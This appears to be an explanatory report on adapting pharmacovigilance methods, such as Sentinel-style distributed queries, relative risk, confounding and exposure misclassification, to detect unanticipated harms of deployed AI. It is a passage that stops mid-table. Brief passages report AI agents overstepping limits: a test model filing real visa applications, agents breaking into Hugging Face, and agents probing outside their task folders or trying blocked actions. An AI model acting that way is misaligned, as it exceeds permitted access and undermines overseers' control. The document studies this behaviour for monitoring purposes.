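# Finding harms nobody anticipated in deployed AI with methods from active drug and vaccine surveillance

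## What active surveillance is and why it might be applied to AI

Active surveillance is a way of finding harms that nobody anticipated when a drug or vaccine went on sale. Analysts take the health records of a defined population, often millions of people, identify those who used the product, and look for medical events that are more common among them than expected. The method doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the product beforehand or sending in a report. Regulators need it because tests before release measure only what the testers thought to measure, so side effects they didn't think of reach the public undetected.

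Developers of AI models are in much the same position. The most serious risks of advanced systems often appear only after deployment, according to *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points to a reason: developers deliberately leave the uses of these systems open, so no one can list them beforehand, and a person's long relationship with a chatbot may develop in ways that are hard to foresee. Here, an unanticipated harm means one that nobody had decided to watch for. Whether the methods that find such harms in medicines could also find them in deployed AI depends on how those methods work and what data exist.

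### Passive and active surveillance

Most monitoring of products after release is passive, meaning that an authority collects reports that users, clinicians or companies choose or are required to send in. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs one such system for drugs and shares another, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Even when the law requires reports, the system is still passive because it relies on somebody to notice the event, connect it with the product and write it down.

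That chain breaks easily when the harm is a common illness. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. A doctor treating an older patient's heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller, and therefore little reason to report it. Reports also leave out everyone who stayed well, so an analyst with 500 reports of an illness cannot tell from them how often it follows use of the product, or whether it is rarer among people who never used it.

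Trials have a different weakness, which is their small size. Studies before approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*). If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of producing no cases. Of 222 new treatments the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, 71 later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a safety communication. The median delay was 4.2 years, according to figures in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*.

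Congress ordered an active surveillance system in section 905 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (*110th Congress Public Law 85*). It set goals of covering 25 million patients by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. It named as sources both federal records, such as those of the Medicare insurance program and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and private ones, such as pharmacy purchases and insurance claims. The section doesn't give reasons for the system, but its wording shows what Congress thought was missing. It singles out people whom approval trials exclude or under-represent, including older people, pregnant women and children, and it provides for further studies where reports cannot settle whether a drug raises a risk. Managed Healthcare Executive (2008) reported that Mark McClellan, a former FDA commissioner, saw the push as part of a wider public interest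 in how companies develop medicines and how patients use them.

The FDA met the mandate with Sentinel, a network that sends standard queries to organisations that keep their own records. Congress also kept passive surveillance. The same section provides for standardised reporting of serious adverse events and lists VAERS among the approaches to use when the active system cannot answer a question.

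### The statistics in one example

A small invented example covers most of the statistical ideas. Suppose 100,000 people use a new AI model for a year, and 20 of them enter hospital with a certain illness. The 100,000 person-years of use are the denominator, and the rate is 20 per 100,000 person-years. Suppose the rate among people who do not use the model is 10 per 100,000. The relative risk is the ratio of the two:

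RR = (20 / 100,000) ÷ (10 / 100,000) = 2

When users of a product fall ill twice as often as expected, chance might explain it, since counts of rare events vary from year to year. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the product has no effect. The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. Under this model, if 10 cases are expected, the probability of 20 or more is 0.0035.

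Suppose the analysts follow up any result with a p-value below 0.05, which here means 16 cases or more. A result that crosses such a threshold is an alert, and an alert with no real effect behind it is a false positive. For a single outcome, the risk of a false positive is just under 5%. If the analysts test 1,000 outcomes as common as this one and the model affects none of them, they should expect about 49 alerts. Anyone searching for harms without naming them beforehand has this problem, because they have to test many outcomes.

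Power is the probability of an alert when the effect is real. If the model doubles the risk, monitoring 100,000 users gives an 84% chance of reaching the alert threshold of 16 cases. With 10,000 users, the count expected without any added risk falls to 1, the threshold falls to 4 cases, and the power drops to 14%.

Confounding is harder to deal with than chance. It is a distortion that arises when exposed and unexposed people differ in ways that themselves affect the outcome. Suppose the illness mostly strikes people with a history of it, and suppose such people are drawn to the model:

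| | Rate per 100,000 | Users | Cases among users | Non-users | Cases among non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of the illness | 55 | 30,000 | 16.5 | 10,000 | 5.5 |
| No history | 5 | 70,000 | 3.5 | 90,000 | 4.5 |
| All | | 100,000 | 20 | 100,000 | 10 |

In this table the model has no effect. Users and non-users fall ill at the same rate among people with a history, and also among people without one, yet the overall relative risk is still 2. Data on ten times as many people would make the p-value far smaller but would not correct the conclusion.

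### New harms, unexpected groups and unexpected rates

A surprise after release can take three forms, and each calls for its own tool.

When a kind of harm is new, nobody has connected it with the product, so analysts don't know which outcome to test. They have to search all recorded outcomes and correct for the false positives that come from running so many tests. Otherwise, somebody has to notice the harm and describe it.

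A known harm may instead turn up in an unexpected group. If 10,000 of the 100,000 users in the earlier example are teenagers, and the model multiplies only their risk by five, they contribute 5 cases instead of 1. The total is then 14 cases against an expected 10, and the chance that it reaches the alert threshold is only 33%. If analysts looked at teenagers separately, the chance of an alert would be 73%. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems throughout their use, notes that a jump in chatbot session length may reflect healthy engagement among adults but dependency among adolescents, a difference that an overall baseline hides. Analysts can address this by breaking results down by group, but they then have to run more tests, with smaller numbers in each.

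The remaining possibility is that a known harm occurs at an unexpected rate. The outcome is already on the list, and the hard part is knowing how many cases to expect. For that, analysts need a denominator, a sound comparison group, and a test they can repeat as data come in.

### What AI incident databases can measure

AI has had a form of passive surveillance for some years. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue drawn largely from press reports. Its numbering had reached incident 1697 by September 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor. Researchers can use these collections to establish that a type of harm has occurred and to study how it came about, but not to tell whether it is becoming more frequent.

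Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICML, list three quantities that a raw count mixes together. In simplified form:

expected reports = harms per unit of use × amount of use × share of harms reported

If reports double, any one of the three may have doubled. Only the first is a measure of danger.

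The researchers tested how much this matters with driverless cars, for which there is outside data to compare against. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. This is still passive surveillance, since the companies send in the reports, but it is mandatory, and the mileage makes it possible to calculate collision rates. The researchers had defined six phases that a type of incident can go through, from no known occurrence through rapid expansion to rare and under control. They assigned a phase to each month from January 2019 to February 2025 twice, once using the AI Incident Database and once using the state's collision records.

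The two agreed in 15.3% of months. Given how often each phase occurred in each series, chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses the gap as a share of the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The database contained no incidents in 54% of the months, while the state recorded collisions in every month. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant match.

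The paper gives the overlap as 85 months although its dates span 74, so the exact kappa is uncertain. The comparison is also uneven. The database covers newsworthy events, including some outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, while the state counts every collision, however minor. This unevenness is part of the finding, because a user cannot correct for it from the database alone. Abraham and colleagues show that a person who knows the industry can read the same reports and identify when deployment changed. They did that reading themselves, and they present it as a demonstration rather than a trial with an independent panel.

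Adjusting for mileage also changed the apparent trend. Over the months with mileage data, raw incidents were flat, while incidents per million miles fell, though the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). For most AI products, nobody outside the company has a comparable measure of use. To study deepfakes, the same researchers had to estimate use from the number of GitHub stars on eight software repositories. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), data on how people use AI models are limited, and analysts often reconstruct them from voluntary company reports and surveys.

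### What adverse-event reporting would add

Several groups want to replace press clippings with a proper reporting system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended one to the state's governor. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest design and describes adverse-event reporting as a passive scheme. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and everyone else could report lesser ones voluntarily. The set would start narrow because broad or vague criteria bring an agency too many low-quality reports. But a narrow list of reportable events leaves out unanticipated harms, so the voluntary channel would have to catch most of them. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary channels suffer from under-reporting.

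Reports can nevertheless capture details that a search of records would miss. Hospitals and insurers store events as codes from a fixed classification, so a search finds only what the codes can express, while a report can describe anything. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts an incident that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, for which no outcome classification has a code. A model under test had been told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and it filed 20 incomplete visa applications over the following tests. The survey behind *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) also collected a detail that a diagnosis code for psychosis leaves out, by asking whether the affected person had come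 to believe the chatbot was conscious.

Reports can also be the first sign of a harm that does have a code. Weidinger and colleagues credit VAERS with helping to reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and to changed dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

The duty to report AI incidents remains patchy. In September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no US law generally required developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said that even this fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting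 Regimes*. In October, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and began to design a process for doing so. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want independent reporting to cover openly available models and AI agents too.

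Better rules would fix much of this for events that someone recognises as incidents, but they would do little for a harm that looks like ordinary misfortune. If a chatbot slightly raised the rate of some common illness among its users, each doctor would see only a patient or two and none would suspect the chatbot, so nobody would report it. Researchers have proposed running repeated statistical tests on user reports to catch patterns sooner, but these tests also work only if people file reports. Defining the question more carefully does not help either if the question names the harm. For example, the question in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) is how many times per year an AI system encourages suicidal thoughts, or fails to discourage them, in conversations where US users seek support over such thoughts. The count and its population are well defined,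 but it can find only the harm it describes.

### Algorithmovigilance and later proposals

The idea of monitoring AI the way we monitor drugs predates current chatbots. Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher, coined the term "algorithmovigilance" after pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for adverse effects. He used it to mean monitoring algorithms "for expected and unexpected effects", as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Does healthcare need an algorithmovigilance movement*. According to the Regenstrief Institute, he argued in a 2021 journal commentary that an algorithm's performance changes with new data, settings and users, so a beneficial tool can become harmful.

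The idea therefore included unexpected effects from the start, but most later work has concerned performance. Balendran and colleagues adapt five practices from drug safety: evaluation after approval, case reports, standardised data, assessment of causes, and publication of known adverse events. For drugs, evaluation after approval means studying outcomes in large and varied populations. For AI, they take it to mean testing the model on data from other hospitals and periods, and asking how it affects clinical work. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* invokes the FDA's surveillance of drugs and calls for regular audits of predictive performance. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service*, or FAMOS, a feasibility study at two sites of Britain's National Health Service, tracked a radiology tool's inputs and outputs, and how often clinicians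 agreed with it.

Such monitoring is useful but rare. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a surveillance plan. But this monitoring checks whether a model still does its job as well as before, so a chatbot can score perfectly while harming some users by giving them exactly the conversation they ask for.

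Other proposals come closer to active surveillance. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes MedLog, a record of every use of a medical AI model, with its inputs, outputs and outcomes, which would give analysts both exposure and outcome in one place. It covers only medical uses, so it would miss someone talking to a general chatbot at home. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) proposes that governments ensure usage data, incidents and remedies are linked. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* adds surveillance for population-level harms to adverse-event reporting, but this surveillance is targeted, so someone must first choose which harms to look for. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for studying AI as an influence on the health of whole populations, but concedes that epidemiology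 has no framework yet for measuring exposure to it. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that complaints and other reactive signals are unlikely to be enough for generative AI in health. This literature still contains few detailed plans for searching a population's recorded outcomes for an excess that nobody had thought to look for.

### The steps of an active system

In drug and vaccine safety, such a search runs in roughly this order:

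1. Analysts define the exposure, meaning contact with the product, with its amount and timing. For AI this would be use of a given model or version. They also settle which recorded events count as outcomes.
2. The organisations that hold the records convert them to a common data model, a shared table format that lets one program run unchanged on all of them.
3. Analysts choose a comparison that limits confounding: similar people who used something else, or the same people at times when they were not exposed.
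4. They scan the outcomes. A tree-based scan statistic tests every branch of an outcome classification at once and corrects for the number of tests.
5. They repeat the analysis as data arrive, with a sequential test, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate fixed however often they look.
6. They run the same analysis on negative controls, pairs of exposure and outcome with no causal link, to see how much bias is left.
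7. They check each alert for data errors and obvious alternative explanations, a stage called signal refinement. If a causal link still looks possible and worth investigating, they have a signal, and a full study can begin.

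## Defining who was exposed to a model and what counts as harm

The first step is to define the exposure and the outcomes. For medicines, pharmacy records supply most of the exposure data. According to Medical Data Models, an online library of medical forms, a dispensing record in Sentinel's common data model has five fields: patient ID, dispensing date, National Drug Code, days supplied and amount dispensed. From these, an analyst can estimate who took which product, from what date, for how long and at what dose.

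The table shows what a comparable record would have to contain for people who talk to a chatbot at home.

| Field for a drug | Equivalent for an AI model | Why it is harder to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Patient ID | The person using the model | People share accounts, hold several, and use more than one company's models |
| National Drug Code | Model version | Providers update models without changing the name |
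| Covered by the same code | System prompt and product wrapper | Many products run on one model, each with its own instructions, filters and tools |
| None | Memory setting | Replies depend on what the system has stored about the user |
| Amount and days supplied | Hours of use | Only the provider has the log, and people misjudge their own use |
| None; analysts infer it from diagnoses | Purpose | One person may want help with code at noon and with a divorce at midnight |
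| Dispensing date | Start date | Most users have used earlier models, and updates arrive in the middle of use |

### Which model a person used

A National Drug Code identifies the manufacturer, product and package, and the tablets under one code contain the same ingredient at the same strength from year to year. An AI model's name does not guarantee that the model stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models in the first round, in September 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated identifier a year later. When Facchini gave it identical prompts, the extra money it gave founders with French names, compared with White American ones, had fallen from 0.30 standard deviations to zero, and the premium for elite universities had fallen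 from 0.47 to 0.37. A joint test of nine such effects showed a significant difference (p = 0.005), although no single change remained significant after the strictest correction for multiple testing.

Companies sometimes replace a model and sometimes only change how they run it, and an outsider cannot tell which OpenAI has done. Facchini found that OpenAI acknowledges changing its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can alter a model's output. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter but the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In October, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but nothing in the replies indicated the change. Providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a model, and no contract that Facchini examined guarantees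 a stable model.

Users of consumer chatbots face the same changes. *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, more conversational without changing its name. For a study of emotional dependency, this is like changing a drug's active ingredient. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the date in November, when the replacement model, GPT-6.2, was already rolling out. During a gradual rollout, two people who open ChatGPT on the same day may be using different models.

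The product around the model changes too. A company normally puts a system prompt (standing instructions) before the user's conversation and adds filters, tools and an interface. The 25 August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* describes new abilities to act on websites where the user has signed in and to start a task when an email arrives. A record that gave only the model's name would not show either change. Public release notes at least give analysts a date on which the exposure changed.

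Some models reach users through other companies, which host them and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A host may substitute a cheaper model without telling users. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers whose distribution didn't match the original model's. Researchers can detect some substitutions from outside. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) had a false alarm rate of 6.9% or less on 26 honest services, and when a different model wrote 10% of the replies, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. But it needs a batch of replies, because a single reply doesn't show whether the model was substituted. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that most such tests are designed to distinguish one model from another, not to detect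 a changed configuration of the same model. None of these tests can establish afterwards which model a particular patient used.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where it stays at a fixed version that no provider can silently update. But no central log of that use exists, so a surveillance system would count these users as unexposed.

### People, doses and dates

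A chatbot account may serve a whole family, unlike a patient ID in an insurance database, which belongs to one person. Someone may also use one company's model at work and another's at home. The form used for *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* lets people tick several platforms, but the options are product names such as ChatGPT and Replika, which do not identify a model version.

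Two people who use the same version of a model for the same number of hours still have different exposures, because the model adapts to each conversation and, if memory is on, to earlier ones. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Harsh Parikh and colleagues connect this to a standard assumption of causal inference, that a treatment comes in a single version. Daily use of one chatbot violates this assumption because each user gets a different treatment. Analysts can still estimate an average effect across those treatments, but the average may hide a severe effect in the few people whose conversations became dangerous.

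Dose is hard to measure precisely even for drugs. *Exposure measurement error when assessing current glucocorticoid use* compared British prescription records with the paper diaries of 78 arthritis patients and found a correlation of only 0.46 between the two measures of current dose. AI providers can count hours and messages exactly, but most outside researchers have to ask users. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's descriptions of their own use with chat logs they had donated. People whose three most common uses included asking the model a certain type of subjective personal question ranked that use near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other common uses. People are therefore more likely to forget or conceal the use most relevant to psychological harm.

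Start dates matter because an exposure can cause only what comes after it. A first prescription gives a fairly clear start date for exposure to a drug, but someone who first used GPT-6.2 in November 2026 may have talked to chatbots daily since 2023. A harm that builds up over years could appear just after the switch and be mistaken for an effect of the new version.

Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide users by model version. Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot, a quarter of them on a version that doubles the risk of the same invented illness, which normally strikes 10 in 100,000 people a year, and the rest on harmless versions. If analysts pool all the users, the relative risk is 1.25 and the chance of an alert is 19%. If they can isolate the harmful version, the chance doubles to 38%, even with a quarter of the users. But if every version doubles the risk, pooling gives an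 84% chance, while analyzing that one version still gives only 38%.

Whether to define exposure broadly or by model version depends on the harm. Facchini found a premium for elite universities in all 16 test runs, across five providers and 13 months, though its size varied. If a harm like this stems from something the models have in common, it could show up in an analysis of "any chatbot", with no version data. Detecting a harm introduced by a single update requires the version and the date. It is therefore sensible to record exposure at the finest level available and run the analysis at several levels, even though this means more tests.

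### Personal and ambient exposure

All of this concerns people who choose to use a model. Parikh and colleagues call their exposure personal and distinguish it from ambient exposure, which reaches people whether or not they use AI. For example, an insurer may use an algorithm to decide the claim of someone who has never used a chatbot, and a hospital may use one to set that person's place in the emergency queue. The distinction comes from research on air pollution, where the concentration of a pollutant in a city differs from the amount each resident breathes in.

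The paper proposes five measures of personal exposure: access, the set of tools a person uses, intensity, purpose and dependency. It proposes three more for the institutions around the user: regulation, the platform's own rules, and properties of the model such as how often the company updates it. It suggests studying personal exposure by following individuals over time, and ambient exposure by comparing whole populations or the periods before and after a policy change. The paper acknowledges limits to this framework. Someone scrolling through health posts that an algorithm selected has both personal and ambient exposure. More use also may not mean more harm, because moderate use could help people whom heavy use would hurt.

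For active surveillance, the main consequence is that people counted as "unexposed" to one AI system may still be affected by others. Comparing chatbot users with non-users can provide some evidence about the effects of chatbots, but it can't measure the effect of an algorithm that handles everyone's insurance claims, because both groups are exposed to it.

The same researchers also explain that providers' logs are not enough because they cover only active users and have no population as a denominator. Using them to study health, they write, is like studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, but that figure doesn't show how often the same illnesses occur in comparable non-users. Logs can also give a skewed picture of what people use AI for. According to *Who Uses AI?* (2026), the top 5% of tasks account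 for 57% of use in chat data but 19% in a survey of workers.

Surveys of the whole population fill part of the gap. Parikh and colleagues analyse a nationally representative 2025 survey of 1,163 US adults, in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. About 20% of college-educated adults used it daily, compared with 8% of those without a college education. About 17% of adults used AI for health, including symptom checkers and fitness apps. The figure was 30% for Black adults, 16% for White adults and 9% for Hispanic adults, though the subgroups were small. These differences matter for surveillance because education and access to doctors also affect health. Use has probably grown since the survey. The researchers found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

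### How misclassified exposure hides a harm

Suppose a model truly doubles the risk of the illness, from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 people a year. Suppose also that 30% of the people whom the database lists as unexposed are in fact users. The rate in the "unexposed" group is then a mixture:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 per 100,000

The observed relative risk is 20 ÷ 13, or 1.54. In general, if p is the share of hidden users in the comparison group,

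observed RR = true RR / (1 + p × (true RR − 1))

The apparent excess risk falls by nearly half, even though the model is as dangerous as before. With 100,000 recorded users, analysts who use the contaminated rate as their baseline expect 13 cases instead of 10, so the alert threshold rises from 16 cases to 20. This lowers the chance of an alert from 84% to 53%, and returning it to 84% would take more than twice as many users.

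A share of 30% is quite plausible. If 57% of adults use AI and the records miss a third of them, about three in ten recorded non-users are users. For a drug that 10% of people take, missing a third of users would leave the relative risk at 1.93, because the hidden users would be a small share of recorded non-users. Using simulations, Hempenius, Groenwold and colleagues (2021), in *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology*, concluded that gaps in drug records have to be fairly large before they matter much. But they also found that missing users distorts the results more as the exposure becomes more common.

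The opposite mistake is to count people as users when they barely touched the product, like patients who collect tablets and never take them. If a quarter of recorded users barely touched it, a true relative risk of 2 appears as 1.75. With both errors, it appears as 1.35.

Over-the-counter drugs are the nearest medical parallel to chatbots, since people obtain them without a prescription. Hempenius and colleagues considered common anti-inflammatory painkillers, assuming that the database misses half of their use and that 5% of patients do not take what they collect. An observed relative risk of 3.5 for stomach and intestinal bleeding would then correspond to a true relative risk of 6.3. Even for prescription drugs, US commercial insurance databases miss every dispensing for 19% of patients, according to *Quantification of missing prescriptions in commercial claims databases*. *The reporting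 of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for drug studies, requires authors to describe how well their database captures exposure. A study of AI would need the same disclosure, probably with a survey or donated logs to estimate p.

These calculations assume that the errors are equally common in people at high and low risk. If they aren't, misclassification can also produce an apparent effect where there is none. In one of the simulations by Hempenius and colleagues, a harmless drug appeared slightly protective, with a relative risk of 0.95, because the error rate was 20% in one risk group and 40% in the other. Chatbot data could easily have this problem if lonely or distressed people under-report their use more than others do.

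### Where harm might leave a record

Once analysts know who was exposed, they need outcomes linked to a person and a date, from sources that cover both users and non-users. Health records are the obvious source, and Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, thinks data from healthcare providers are probably the best way to get representative figures on chatbot harm. But a general-purpose model may also cause harm well outside medicine.

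| Record | Harms that might appear | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses and hospital visits | Psychosis, self-harm, poisoning after bad advice | Covers only people who seek care |
| Deaths | Suicide, fatal accidents | Rare events, with little detail on circumstances |
| Prescriptions | New use of antipsychotics or sleeping pills | Doctors prescribe one drug for several conditions |
| School records | Falling grades, absence, false accusations of cheating | Schools record these differently |
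| Employment and benefits | Job loss, lower earnings | The cause is usually missing |
| Fraud reports | Voice cloning, fake video calls | Many victims never report, and the victim is rarely the user |
| Court records | Wrongful arrest, invented legal citations | Slow, and few disputes reach court |

*The Watchtower Imperative* gives real examples from several of these areas, including a finance employee who transferred $25 million after a video meeting with fake colleagues. In that case, criminals used the AI and somebody else suffered the loss. A drug normally harms the person who takes it, so analysts can link prescriptions to that person's later diagnoses. Linking AI use to the user's own later losses would miss the victims of fraud, so analysts would have to treat exposure as ambient and look for a rise in fraud across the whole population.

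Outcome records are also incomplete. If doctors record only half of all cases, among users and non-users alike, the relative risk stays at 2 but the number of cases available for analysis halves. In the running example, the chance of an alert falls from 84% to 54%. The problem is worse if exposure changes whose cases get recorded. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms may visit a doctor less often, and Parikh and colleagues list the effect of AI advice on care-seeking among the open questions. If users' cases are half as likely to be recorded as non-users' cases, a true doubling of risk won't show up in the data. Deaths and emergency admissions are less vulnerable because recording them depends less on a person's decision to seek help.

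Other harms may leave no record. A person may become dependent on a chatbot without meeting the criteria for any diagnosis, lose a skill through lack of practice, or form false beliefs that never bring them to a clinic or a court. *The Watchtower Imperative* describes dependency and skill loss as harms that build up over months. It also notes that nobody has systematically documented the loss of professional judgement among people who rely on AI early in their careers.

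Researchers can look for such harms by questioning people directly. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of depression. It would measure their chatbot use over 12 months through self-reports and app logs, and count a teenager as a case if they were diagnosed with depression or scored 11 or more on a depression questionnaire. The questionnaire would identify cases among teenagers who never see a doctor, but only for a harm the researchers had already chosen to measure. For unanticipated harms, analysts depend mostly on records that institutions keep for other reasons.

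### AI agents as the study population

One recent proposal avoids most of these measurement problems by studying the machines instead of their users. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, treat AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, as members of a cohort, a group that researchers follow over time. They model the design on the Nurses' Health Study, which followed more than 100,000 American nurses and helped connect smoking with disease. Each agent is one participant. Its underlying model plays the part of its genes, its age is the number of tasks it has completed, and the exposures are things it does unprompted. (The phrase "AI epidemiology" has a further meaning in Tempest-Walters (2025), in *AI Epidemiology*, where the exposures are ratings of a model's outputs and the outcome is whether an expert overrides them.)

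In their first study, Jiang and Colditz enrolled 200 agents built on nine models from five developers and gave each the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a closed test environment. The exposure was "curiosity", defined as opening a file in the task folder that the task didn't need. The outcome was "probing", defined as going beyond the assignment, for example by searching outside the folder or trying a blocked action. Agents showed curiosity in 23% of tasks and probed in 18%. After adjustment for the model, the task and how far the agent had got, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high once an agent had been curious in the same task (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). Agents became less curious as they completed more tasks, but they did not probe less.

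The second study followed 106 agents through 20 tasks each. Agents that had more often checked the data before choosing a method were less likely to get the next answer wrong or omit it (odds ratio 0.82 per standard deviation increase in checking). When two agents on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong 19% of the time, so knowing the model version was not enough to predict the outcome.

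Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity (opening an unnecessary file) could avoid about a quarter of probing (looking outside the folder), if curiosity causes probing. This is doubtful, because the two acts are similar and a general tendency to explore could produce both. Jiang and Colditz caution that the results demonstrate the method and do not describe agents in real use.

The design solves much of the exposure problem because the researchers know each agent's model and setup from its first task and have a log of every action in every task. Similar logs from deployed agents would let analysts search for behaviour nobody had listed in advance. However, these two studies scored only the behaviours in their protocols, and neither measured harm to a person.

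## Querying many databases without pooling their records

Analysts can detect a rare side effect only by counting cases across a very large population, and few insurers or hospitals cover enough people. Copying everyone's records into one national database would solve this, but patients and the organisations that hold the records have good reasons to object. Sentinel, the FDA's network, leaves the records where they are and sends the analysis to them.

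### The path of one query

One completed Sentinel study concerned ustekinumab (brand name Stelara), a drug that suppresses the immune system. The FDA wanted to know whether people with Crohn's disease who took it developed serious infections more often than its label suggested. To find out, Sentinel relied on records that its data partners, mainly insurers and large health systems, prepare in advance. Each partner regularly extracts new records from its billing and medical systems. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, each partner then removes or masks directly identifying patient information and converts the rest into Sentinel's common data model.

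After conversion, the column of dispensing dates, for example, has the same name and format at every organisation. Sentinel keeps the source's diagnosis and drug codes. OMOP, the other widely used model, translates local codes into a shared vocabulary, which makes data from different countries easier to combine but can lose detail where two codes don't quite match. Sentinel also builds its model around enrolment, the dates on which an insurer covered each person. Without those dates, an analyst could not tell someone who stayed well from someone whose bills had started going to another company.

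Before anyone can use the new data, the partner runs a quality program that checks more than 900 parameters, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). The first level of checks looks for missing tables, variables and values, and the second looks for contradictions between tables. At the third level, staff at the operations centre compare the data with the partner's previous update, because a sudden halving of diagnoses is more likely to be a processing error than a real improvement in health. The partner explains anything odd, and the centre then approves the data.

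The centre adapts a standard program by specifying which codes identify the drug, the disease and the infections, who qualifies for the study, and how long to follow them. It sends the same program to the partners, who run it behind their own firewalls and return the output, which the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* says is "typically in summary form". The centre combines the results and reports to the FDA. In the ustekinumab study, the agency concluded that the existing warning about infections was adequate. Scans that test many outcomes at once follow the same process.

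### Size and delay

As of April 2024, the network held over 1.3 billion person-years of data under more than 371 million patient identifiers. Of these, 128.7 million belonged to members still enrolled and accruing new data. By October 2025, the network held 1.5 billion person-years of data and had 138.7 million current members, according to database statistics from the Sentinel Initiative.

People who change insurers may receive a second identifier, and because each partner masks identities separately, nobody at the centre can tell that both belong to the same person. The October 2025 data cover 1.5 billion person-years across 405 million identifiers, an average of about 3.7 years each. That is long enough to study an infection or an allergic reaction, but often too short to study a cancer that takes a decade to appear.

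The data also arrive late. As of October 2025, the Medicaid records ended in 2021, and the figures for 2024 and possibly 2023 were still incomplete. Such a delay is tolerable for a drug that stays on the market for thirty years, but with similar delays an AI model could disappear before analysts had complete records of its first year. Facchini found that only one of four AI models was still available under the same identifier a year later. During a 2023 shortage of the cancer drug methotrexate, the FDA got faster data from a more frequently updated subset of Sentinel and from TriNetX Live, a network of health records that most contributors refresh every one to four weeks.

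### What summary tables keep and lose

For a simple comparison, each partner needs to return only four numbers: cases and person-years among people who took the product, and the same among people who did not. The centre must still keep each partner's numbers separate. Suppose two insurers study a harmless product. One has older members, few of whom use it, and the other has younger members, most of whom do. If the condition being studied is more common in older people, adding the two insurers' numbers together would make the product look protective.

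| | Exposed person-years | Exposed cases | Unexposed person-years | Unexposed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer with older members | 10,000 | 5 | 90,000 | 45 |
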